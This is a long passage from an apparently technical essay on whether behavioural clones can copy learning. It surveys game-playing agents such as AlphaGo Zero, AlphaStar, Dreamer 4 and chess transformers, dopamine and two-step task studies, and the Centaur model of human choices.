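$$\Delta\sigma \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma} \qquad\qquad \Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\; z_t$$

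On the left, $\sigma$ is the clone's weights and $a$ is the move a person made in position $s$. The update makes that move more likely, whether or not the person won. On the right, $\rho$ is the second network's weights, $a_t$ is a move that network made, and $z_t$ is the result of the game. The update makes the network's moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Some bad moves occur in games the network wins, but over many games they occur more often in losses.

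The reinforced network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the clone. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations before each move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 per cent against Pachi.

AlphaGo itself looks ahead using a tree search, in which a policy network suggests moves to examine. The network trained to imitate human moves was more useful for this than the stronger network trained further by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The stronger network still contributed to the search, because its games against itself were used to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

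### Learning from search

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a single network with random weights. For each position $s$, the network outputs a probability $p_a$ for every move and a value $v$, its estimate of the final result. The program improves by repeating three steps:

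1. It searches before each move, running 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The network evaluates each new position that a simulation reaches.
2. It picks a move according to how often the simulations tried each one, and plays against itself in this way until the game ends.
3. It updates the network so that the network's output, without any search, moves closer to the search's choices and to the actual result.

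Within a simulation, the program takes the move with the highest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$ at each position. $Q$ is the average value found so far after that move, and $U$ is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had few visits:

$$U(s,a) = k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of visits, and $k$ is a constant. The bonus resembles the one in the upper confidence bound rule for slot machines.

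Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70 per cent and move B 30 per cent. Out of 100 simulations, 20 try A and reach poor positions, while 80 try B because it leads to better ones. The search probabilities are therefore 20 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B, and training shifts the network's probabilities toward these values. The next search from a similar position starts with better suggestions and can look further ahead after B.

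The loss for each position is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the result, $\pi_a$ is the search's probability for move $a$, and the last term keeps the weights small. The middle term is the cloning loss, with the search as teacher. AlphaGo Zero therefore learns partly by cloning, but its teacher is its own network combined with search, so each improvement in the clone also improves the teacher. A clone trained on a fixed set of recordings lacks this feedback.

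AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess and shogi (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it was the first program to show that one design can be both general and strong.

### A better predictor that played worse

For comparison, Silver and colleagues used human games to train a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's. This network predicted 60.4 per cent of the human moves in its test set, more than any earlier network, and predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

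The difference in training targets probably explains much of this result. A network trained to predict human moves has to reproduce human mistakes, and it loses accuracy if it plays a better move that people do not choose. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, but it later preferred variations that professionals had not known.

Silver and colleagues also trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and played it against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and used hand-designed features. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11. The programs differed in several ways, so this result does not show that starting from human games did harm.

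### Improving a move and improving the player

AlphaGo Zero uses both search, which improves a move during play while the weights stay fixed, and weight updates, which improve the player from one game to the next. Its results can be used to estimate how much each contributes.

The program used 1,600 simulations per move throughout the three-day run. It played randomly at the start, but by the end it played better than the earlier program that had played Lee Sedol. Since the search procedure had not changed, the improvement came from the weights, which the program had updated on 700,000 batches of positions.

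After the 40-day run, Silver and colleagues tested the final network with and without search. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score less than one point in 100,000 games against the same network with search. The network alone was also slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had a rating of 3,144 with its own search.

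AlphaGo Zero with frozen weights does not improve with practice, however much it searches, because it does not carry its search tree from one game to the next. In his exchange with Byrnes, Wyeth assumed access to the game simulator. This access would let an imitator search and therefore play better, but the imitator would still need to store what it found to keep improving.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to determine which position follows each move. MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a substitute for these rules. Its network converts the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. It then calculates the next hidden state from the current one and a possible action, and predicts a policy, a value and a reward for each state. The hidden states do not have to match real positions as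 long as they lead to accurate predictions for planning.

MuZero played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level and set a new record on the Atari games. But its model of the game is part of its weights, so freezing the weights also freezes the model. If a rule changed after training, MuZero's search would keep using the old rule.

### StarCraft with human data and without

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) plays StarCraft II, in which players build bases and armies in real time and see only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues used a model-free method to avoid the problems that search has with an inaccurate model of the game.

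A recurrent network first learned to copy human StarCraft play from 971,000 recordings of games by the top 22 per cent of players, all rated above 3,500. It then trained on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. The resulting clones had an average rating of 3,699 in online games, better than 84 per cent of human players but about 2,500 points below the cutoff for the second set of games. A StarCraft game involves thousands of actions, so accumulated small errors may account for part of the gap.

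Reinforcement learning then continued for 44 days in a league of agents that played one another. Some agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones, and the league regularly added frozen copies of its agents as opponents. The final agents for the game's three races reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

This does not mean that reinforcement learning would have been better off without the human games. In smaller experiments with one map and one race, Vinyals and colleagues varied how much human data they used:

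| Training | Test rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the clone's choices | 1,400 |
| The same, with human build orders to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that never acts is rated 0 and the game's easiest built-in computer opponent is rated 418. With the limited training in these experiments, reinforcement learning without human data did not reach 418.

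Exploration is difficult because an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it starts building aircraft, which it does not know how to use. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of well-chosen actions needed to use them well. Cloning gives the agent a range of working strategies, which reinforcement learning can then improve.

### Minecraft from recordings

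Minecraft poses a similar exploration problem. Players have to collect materials and make a series of tools before they can mine a diamond, and each game takes place in a new, randomly generated world. Many people post gameplay videos, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and Zhokhov (2022) therefore used a small set of labelled recordings to train a network to infer players' actions from video. They then used the network to label a huge collection of online videos and trained a clone on those videos.

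After further training by imitation and reinforcement learning, the clone became the first agent to craft diamond tools, which can take a skilled person more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Baker and colleagues described the tasks used in this training as impossible to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning.

For diamonds, that judgement did not hold for long. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3, a model-based agent, collected diamonds without any human data. Every agent the researchers trained found them within 100 million steps. Finding a diamond is easier than making a tool from it, but the result suggests that whether an agent needs human examples depends partly on its learning algorithm.

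*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to get diamonds from recordings alone. In the first of three training phases, a transformer learned a world model, which predicts how the video will continue after given mouse and keyboard actions. In the second, the researchers added outputs that predict the recorded player's actions and the rewards. This gave them a model that imitated the player and a way to score its play.

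In the third phase, the clone practised inside the world model, starting from recorded situations and choosing actions while the world model generated what would happen next. Training made actions more likely if they led to better results than expected and less likely if they led to worse ones. As with AlphaStar, a penalty kept the agent's behaviour close to that of the original clone.

The diamond task requires a sequence of more than 20,000 actions. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 did substantially better than the VPT agent trained only on recordings, while using 100 times less data. The two systems have different networks, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the improvement. Still, Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can go beyond the strategies in its recordings without new experience of the real game, provided its weights can change while it practises.

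### Model-free and model-based teachers

Byrnes's examples include the deep Q-network, which is model-free, and AlphaZero, which is model-based. The difference matters when copying a trained player. A deep Q-network or AlphaStar chooses its actions without search, so a clone with a similar network can use about as much computation as the original. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations before each move, and a clone without search has to produce a similar move without them.

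Whether a system started from human games or learned only from self-play matters much less if the aim is to copy the player's improvement. AlphaStar and AlphaGo Zero both improved because training changed their weights, so a clone of either with frozen weights would need another way to improve.

A model-based learner may be harder to copy because its updates depend on the results of its searches. In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. At about 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, it ran more than a trillion simulations. Copying MuZero would also require copying the changes to its model.

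But a frozen transformer can represent model-based learners whose models are very small, such as UCB-VI in the proof by Lin, Bai and Mei. Whether the clone can represent a learner therefore depends more on how much the learner has to store and update than on whether it uses a model.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess engine's search a network can reproduce without searching. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion training examples and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days.

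They trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. During play, the network evaluates each legal move in a separate forward pass and picks the move with the highest score. It does not generate the opponent's possible replies.

The researchers compared it with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. These are the Elo ratings from their tournament:

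| Player | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | 2,299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | not tested | 2,711 |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 (policy) or 1,992 (value) | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 (policy) or 2,418 (value) | 2,858 |

Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs differ in their inputs and training, which makes direct comparisons difficult. The transformer reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people on the chess site Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in its training data, so it must have learned something that generalises to new positions.

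The transformer still trailed its teacher by 412 rating points, so it would score about 8.5 points in 100 games against the teacher. In smaller networks of equal total size, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7 per cent with 2 layers to 81.3 per cent with 16, then fell to 79.5 per cent with 32. The deeper networks also had narrower layers, so the experiment does not show that depth beyond 16 layers is useless in general.

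A small network trained to predict only Stockfish's best move solved 65.7 per cent of the puzzles, while one trained to predict the value of every move solved 83.3 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues found that the gap was largely because the second method provides many more training examples from the same games.

*Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that a transformer trained with a better loss function matched AlphaZero with search on the puzzles. In the tournament, though, AlphaZero with search finished 171 points ahead of the largest transformer. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) agrees with Ruoss and colleagues that Stockfish's search cannot yet be copied perfectly. More recently, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained such a network with the newer Stockfish 17 as the teacher.

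These results weaken the argument that a network cannot reproduce a long computation because it has too few layers. Sixteen layers were enough to approximate much of what Stockfish finds by search. But the network did not copy any learning, because Stockfish did not improve while it produced the training data, and the researchers shuffled the positions before training. The network's input describes the current board but not the earlier moves, so the network cannot recognise a repeated position. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a separate check to avoid draws by repetition.

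To compress a learning process in the same way, researchers would need examples of completed learning runs, each of which takes far longer than 50 milliseconds. AlphaGo Zero's shorter run took three days, so 8,864 days would allow fewer than 3,000 such runs, even ignoring its additional hardware. Laskin and colleagues needed no more than that for the Dark Room task, but it is unclear how many learning histories a clone would need to copy learning in games as different as chess and Go.

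### Clones that beat the players they copied

The best evidence that cloning can go beyond its data comes from models trained on the games of weaker chess players. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models received each game's moves as text, without the players' ratings or a picture of the board.

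The first network reached a rating of about 1,450 and the second reached about 1,500, so both played better than anyone whose games they had copied. The third did not exceed the 1,500 rating limit in its training data.

This worked only at a low temperature. The temperature is a setting that controls how often a network picks something other than its most likely move. At a temperature of 1, an ideal clone picks each move as often as the players in its data did. If there are $k$ players, and each supplies the same share of the moves in every kind of position, the clone's average reward is

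$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the policy of player $i$ and $\bar f$ is the average of all their policies. An average cannot be higher than the highest number in it, so the clone cannot beat the best player.

A low temperature turns the average into a majority vote. Suppose every position has ten legal moves. One player always plays the best move in the opening but plays randomly in the endgame, and a second player does the opposite. If openings and endgames are equally common, each player plays the best move 55 per cent of the time.

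A model trained to imitate both players gives the best move a probability of 55 per cent in every position, and each other move 5 per cent. At a temperature of 1, it plays no better than they do. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the best move, which neither player could do in both parts of the game.

The vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. If most of them choose the same bad move in a position, the clone will choose it every time. Zhang and colleagues found that move choices varied less in the data with higher rating limits. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of a 1,500 player and a 2,000 player. All three networks were also small and had to track the board from the moves alone, which may have limited how well they played.

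Measurements of individual moves support the explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first network's agreement with Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Its average chance of winning after a move rose by only 2.15 percentage points, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is what one would expect if the network mainly avoided occasional serious mistakes. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of new abstract reasoning or of solutions that a human expert could not devise.

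A clone in Byrnes's proposed test could beat every recorded score in its first game by avoiding mistakes in this way. To show that it had also copied the teacher's learning, the clone would have to keep raising its scores as it played.

### Frozen players against people who can learn

None of these comparisons measured whether a cloned player improves over repeated games after training. Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar online through anonymous accounts so that opponents would not know who they were playing. They wanted to measure its strength under roughly constant conditions, and they note that the ratings do not directly measure how easily people could exploit it in repeated play.

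The chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues normally plays the same move in a given position. The researchers added some randomness to its first five moves in online games because opponents could otherwise have repeated a winning game. They could not rule out that people who played it often would still find weaknesses. A person who found one could exploit it again in the next game because the network would have no record of the loss.

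The clones also had little chance to learn how players improve. AlphaGo's first network trained on randomly selected positions, the chess transformer on shuffled ones, and the networks of Zhang and colleagues on the moves of single games. Lichess's public archive identifies the players, so researchers could put each player's games in chronological order and train a clone on years of progress.

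## Learning in brains, and models trained to copy people's choices

The text that language models imitate comes from people, who keep learning throughout their lives. Neuroscientists have studied how much of this learning requires lasting changes in the brain, similar to changes in a network's weights, and how much can happen through brain activity alone. Psychologists have also trained networks to copy the choices people make while learning simple tasks, which is behavioural cloning from human demonstrations.

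### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

Neurons pass signals to one another across synapses. A stronger synapse has more effect on the receiving neuron, so synapses are the brain's closest equivalent to weights.

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that the brain learns from rewards using a signal much like the temporal-difference error. Their evidence came from dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first, these neurons fired a burst when a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the burst followed the cue and the juice itself had little effect. If the juice then failed to arrive, the neurons briefly stopped firing when it was due.

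The temporal-difference error behaves in the same way. If $V(s)$ is the return an animal expects in situation $s$, the error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Suppose the juice is worth 1 and, for simplicity, $\gamma$ is also 1. When the monkey expects nothing, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the situation that follows the cue has a value of 1. The cue comes without warning, so it produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The expected juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

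In the standard account, dopamine carries this error to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, where a positive error makes the animal more likely to repeat what it just did. This is called model-free learning because it requires no knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes. But animals can also choose an action because of the outcome they expect, even if that action has never earned them a reward. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two kinds of learning.

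### The two-step task

In the two-step task, a participant first chooses between two symbols. One leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, and the other does the reverse. Each screen then offers two options, each with some chance of paying out money. These chances drift slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

The informative trials are those in which a rare transition leads to a reward. Suppose the participant currently values every option at 0.5. She picks the left symbol, which usually leads to the pink screen, but the blue screen appears. She chooses an option there and wins.

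A model-free learner credits the left symbol because choosing it ended in a reward. With a step size of 0.5, the symbol's value rises to 0.75, and the learner picks it again.

A model-based learner credits the option on the blue screen, which now has a value of 0.75, and works out how best to get back to it. The best option on the pink screen is still worth 0.5. The two symbols are therefore worth

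$$\text{left: } 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575 \qquad \text{right: } 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

This learner switches to the right symbol, although the left one has just led to a win.

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each. A reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as model-free learning predicts. The size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts. In a fitted model that mixes both kinds of value, the median weights across participants were 61 per cent for the model-free values and 39 per cent for the model-based ones.

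Many later experiments have found a similar mixture. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* lists about twenty studies of human choices, and in most of them a hybrid fit the choices better than either kind of learning alone. The exact proportions are less informative because, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out, the original task gave people little incentive to plan, and they might plan more if planning brought more reward.

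Daw and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains and found that activity in the striatum reflected both model-free and model-based predictions. The model-based part was larger in people whose choices were more model-based. This is a problem for the standard account of dopamine, in which the striatum learns only from model-free errors, so its activity should reflect past rewards but not the structure of the task. However, the scans measured blood oxygen, which also responds to signals from other brain areas, so they do not show that dopamine neurons use a model. Daw and colleagues suggest that model-based predictions might help to train the model-free system. The Dyna systems described earlier do something similar when they learn from simulated experience.

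### Learning through activity and learning through synapses

The dopamine account explains how rewards could change synapses, but an animal might also adapt without changing them. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argued that dopamine slowly adjusts the synapses of the prefrontal cortex over many related tasks. The resulting circuit would then be able to learn a new task of the same kind through its activity alone. RL², the recurrent network trained on reward, works the same way.

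Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues supported the idea with simulated networks, one of which learned the two-step task in a way that seemed model-based. This interpretation may be wrong. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained a similar network, and the changes in its preferences after each outcome looked more like those of a Bayesian learner, which tracks how likely it is that each second-stage state is currently the better one. Such a learner can repeat and change its choices in the same pattern as a planner.

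Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, looked for the two kinds of learning in mice. A thirsty mouse could lick a spout on its left or its right for water. One side was more likely to give water, for example 60 per cent of the time against 10 per cent, and the better side could change every 60 to 80 trials without warning. Within a session, a skilled mouse followed these changes by favouring the side that had recently given water more often. Over weeks of daily sessions, the mice became better at using recent rewards to choose a side.

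The researchers interfered with the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, in three experiments:

- **Blocking new synaptic changes during training.** Five mice produced a protein in this area that, under blue light, blocks an enzyme needed to strengthen synapses. The light came on for three seconds after every choice in 30 sessions. For the first five days, these mice did about as well as five control mice, but then they fell behind and were still behind at the end.
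- **Blocking new synaptic changes in experts.** Five other mice learned the task normally before the researchers began using the light in every second session. It had no detectable effect on how well the mice followed the changes.
- **Silencing the area in experts.** The researchers briefly switched off the orbitofrontal cortex in about 13 per cent of trials. In those trials, past rewards had very little influence on the choice, and the mice relied more on a fixed preference for one side.

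These results fit the account of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues. The mice needed synaptic changes in the orbitofrontal cortex to become skilled as quickly as normal. Once skilled, they seemed to need activity in that area but no further synaptic changes there.

However, the protein blocked only some forms of synaptic change, and only in one area. Skilled mice may still have learned from each reward by changing synapses in the striatum, where dopamine learning happens in the standard account. Five mice are also too few to rule out a small effect. Mice trained with the light learned more slowly, but they still learned something, perhaps through changes elsewhere in the brain.

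An expert mouse under the light resembles a frozen network that adapts through its activations. It can find out which side is currently better because its brain already has a circuit for tracking this. A novice mouse has to build that circuit, and the experiment suggests that it needs lasting synaptic changes to do so efficiently. Byrnes makes roughly the same distinction for language models. The expert also has very little to track, since a single number, the difference in value between the two sides, is enough to guide its next choice.

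Rats can learn a rule that makes a recent reward a poor guide to the next choice. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) trained four rats in a maze with three foraging patches, each with two places where a rat might find a reward. The chance of a reward in a patch fell while a rat stayed there and recovered after the rat moved to another. At first, the rats usually stayed until the rewards stopped. After several days, they often left a good patch for a short visit to a worse one, then returned to the good one even if the worse one had just rewarded them.

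Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex changed as well. Early in training, a reward and a missing reward shifted the activity in opposite directions. Later, either outcome shifted it towards the pattern associated with leaving the patch, as it should if the rat expects the patch to run out.

This is difficult to explain with the simplest dopamine account, in which a reward always makes the preceding action more attractive. A temporal-difference learner could still do this if its description of the situation included how long the rat had been in the patch. Sun and colleagues did not measure synapses, so their recordings show that the network's activity changed, but not which physical changes caused this.

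### Byrnes's model of the brain

Byrnes thinks the brain does model-based reinforcement learning, in a broad sense, with a large role for learned models of the world. In online comments, Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a set of areas that build different kinds of models, such as models of bodily sensations or movements. When someone looks at an object, the active visual model balances what the person expects to see against input from the eyes. When the person imagines an object, the model no longer has to match that input.

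He also divides a learning system into a store of information, an algorithm that updates the store, and an algorithm that queries it. When a language model trains on text, the store is its weights, the backward pass and the resulting weight changes update them, and the forward pass queries them. In his view, people write both algorithms as readable code, and only the contents of the store are hard to interpret. He is very confident that this will still be true when AI transforms the world.

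The prefrontal account does not fit this division well, because in it one learning algorithm produces another, which is then kept in the store. DiscoRL is a clearer exception, because nobody wrote its update rule by hand.

Neuroscientists also disagree about how far the brain is model-based. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes the prevailing theory, in which a goal-directed system takes account of a task's structure and a separate habitual system relies on simpler associations. Brain scans by Daw and colleagues suggest that the two systems are less separate. Researchers also disagree about what the apparently habitual choices are. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers whether people store pairs of actions as single units, which could make a planner look model-free.

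Byrnes uses the term "model-based" loosely enough to cover most of these possibilities. His argument about clones needs only the weaker claim that people acquire new concepts through lasting changes in the brain, so it does not depend on which possibility is correct. The mouse experiments support a claim of this kind for one brain area and one simple skill, but they cannot rule out that a frozen network could acquire concepts in another way.

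### Centaur, a clone of 60,000 people

Centaur is the largest attempt so far to imitate people's decisions in experiments. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text, with the instructions followed by every choice and its outcome in order. The collection, Psych-101, includes bandit tasks, memory tests and the two-step task.

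They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a set of added weights, equal in number to 0.15 per cent of the originals. They applied the cloning loss only to the words that recorded a person's choice. Since the input contained everything from earlier in the session, Centaur could learn how choices change with experience, much as a network can in algorithm distillation.

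Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. The average loss was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the extra training, and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 56 and 57 per cent for the choice the person made. Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

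The comparison favours Centaur in one respect, because Centaur could adjust to each participant based on the earlier part of the session. Each specialised model used a single set of parameters for all participants, so it could not adjust to someone who learned unusually fast or liked to take risks.

Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data. The training data included the two-step task as a story about spaceships, and one test changed the story to magic carpets. Centaur's loss on the magic carpet version was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a model that mixed model-based and model-free learning. Another test used a bandit with three options, while no bandit in the training data had three. Centaur's loss on it was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the specialised model.

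### When Centaur runs on its own choices

A good prediction score does not prove that a clone has copied a person's learning. In these tests, the clone sees the person's real choices up to each point, and those choices already reflect what the person has learned.

Suppose someone playing a two-armed bandit repeats her last choice 90 per cent of the time and switches only when the other machine seems better. A model that always gives a 90 per cent probability to the last choice will predict her choices fairly well, with a loss of just 0.33. But if the model plays by itself, it will switch at random one time in ten, because it learns nothing from what the machines pay.

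Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur respond to its own earlier choices. They used the horizon task, a two-option bandit task that tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur scored 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In the two-step task, its simulated participants ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based, as real participants do.

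The score comparison is not very strict. It treated Centaur and people as equivalent if their averages differed by less than 3 points, a margin slightly larger than the standard deviation among the people. Averages also don't show whether a player improved, since someone who starts badly and ends well can have the same average as someone who never improves.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) looked at this more closely and reached a less favourable conclusion. Centaur again predicted people's choices well in the horizon task. But when it played by itself, the number of choices left did not affect its behaviour as it affects people's, and its choices did not improve over time as people's do. It also failed to reproduce human behaviour in a reversal task, where the better option changes without warning.

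These failures may occur because small errors build up once Centaur's own choices fill its input, or because Centaur predicts people partly through a shortcut like the one in the example. The problem that Ortega and colleagues analysed, in which the teacher knows something the model cannot see, probably does not explain them, because participants in a bandit experiment do not know the payouts in advance and Centaur sees the whole session.

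*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* praises Centaur's predictions but questions whether the model achieves them by engaging with the tasks. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested Centaur on things that people cannot do. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, he and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. They could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. These tests show that Centaur does not have human limits in general, but they provide little evidence about whether it learns like a person in a bandit task.

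Bowers's other objection is that Centaur does not explain anything about human thought. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a similar criticism, although it describes the Psych-101 data as valuable. Binz and colleagues partly concede the point in their original paper, saying that the next step is to turn the model into a theory. As an example of how Centaur could help, they looked for choices that it predicted well and a simpler model did not, and used these to improve the simpler model until it fitted about as well as Centaur.

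Binz has also suggested trying out experiments on Centaur before running them on people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) supports this use, but only with continual checks against new human data. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), which carried out such a check, an automated system developed theories from the choices of participants simulated by Centaur, and the researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments. Centaur may therefore be useful for studying preferences, but this work does not answer the criticism about learning, because the tests measured how often people picked each option in a pair, not how their choices changed with experience.

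### Very small networks fitted to individuals

Ji-An and colleagues took the opposite approach to Centaur's, training small recurrent networks, some with only one to four units, to predict the choices of a single animal. On each trial, the network updates its state using the last action, its outcome and the reward. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 weights, which stay fixed after training, so its only memory of the session is the one or two numbers in its state.

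These networks outperformed more than 30 established models at predicting the choices of monkeys, rats and mice. Two units were often enough for tasks with two actions. Networks with 5 to 20 units best fitted the choices of people, who did more complicated tasks.

A network this small is also possible to understand. A one-unit network stores only the strength of the animal's preference, which the researchers express as

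$$L = \log\frac{P(A_1)}{P(A_2)}$$

where $P(A_1)$ and $P(A_2)$ are the probabilities of the two actions. At $L = 0$ the animal has no preference, and at $L = 2.2$ it picks the first action about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then plot how much $L$ changes after each outcome.

Different learning rules produce different plots. If the first action goes unrewarded, a simple Bayesian learner treats this as evidence for the second action and may come to prefer it. A model-free learner only loses its preference, so $L$ moves towards 0. The one-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices behaved mostly like the model-free learner. In a two-unit network, the value of an unrewarded action drifted towards the value of the other action, an effect the standard models had missed. A model-free model with this drift added predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

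A network trained on data from only one animal needed 500 to 3,000 trials to beat the standard models, but each person had done only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on data from all the participants, then trained a small one to match the large network's probabilities for each person. With this two-step training, 350 trials from a mouse were enough in a task that had otherwise required 3,000.

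A network has to store very little to follow this kind of learning, which is the main finding for the dispute about clones. A frozen network can easily update two numbers after each reward, but this is little evidence about whether it could copy a learner that builds up thousands of connected concepts.

### Minutes of learning and years of learning

Centaur's training data come from many people but cover very little of each person's learning. Participants in Psych-101 made 178 choices on average, which would take about 15 minutes at five seconds per choice. From many years of earlier learning, they could already read the instructions, knew what a reward was and understood that one slot machine might pay out more often than another. They only had to learn a few facts about the task during the session. Byrnes's argument is about learning over much longer periods, so even a perfect score for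 Centaur would not contradict it.

More participants would not solve this problem, because even a million 15-minute sessions would not show how one person becomes an engineer. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) goes a little further by modelling the same people across 12 tasks. This can show whether someone who takes risks in one task also takes them in another, but the tasks do not build on one another as mathematics lessons do.

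A related limitation of the small networks is that each applies a single learning rule to all the trials it models. Hattori and colleagues found that a mouse's learning rule changes with experience, since novices use past rewards less than experts do. A network with two units and fixed weights has little capacity to represent both the current values and this slower change.

Records of slower learning exist for animals, but they are long. In a study by Sun and colleagues, four rats each made about 9,500 choices in roughly a week while learning how patches run out and recover. At Psych-101's rate of about 24 tokens per choice, one rat's record would take about 225,000 tokens, seven times the longest session Centaur was trained on. A clone would also need recordings from far more than four rats to learn how rats in general discover this pattern.

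## Tests of language models that learn in use with their weights fixed

Centaur predicted the choices of people who were learning a task. Researchers can also have a language model attempt a task itself several times with its weights frozen, and measure whether it improves.

A model that improves during such a test may have learned to do so in post-training rather than by imitating text. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning on problems where the model acts, sees the result and tries again, which could teach it to use feedback. To separate the effects of the two kinds of training, researchers would have to run the same test on a base model, which has trained only on text, and on its post-trained version.

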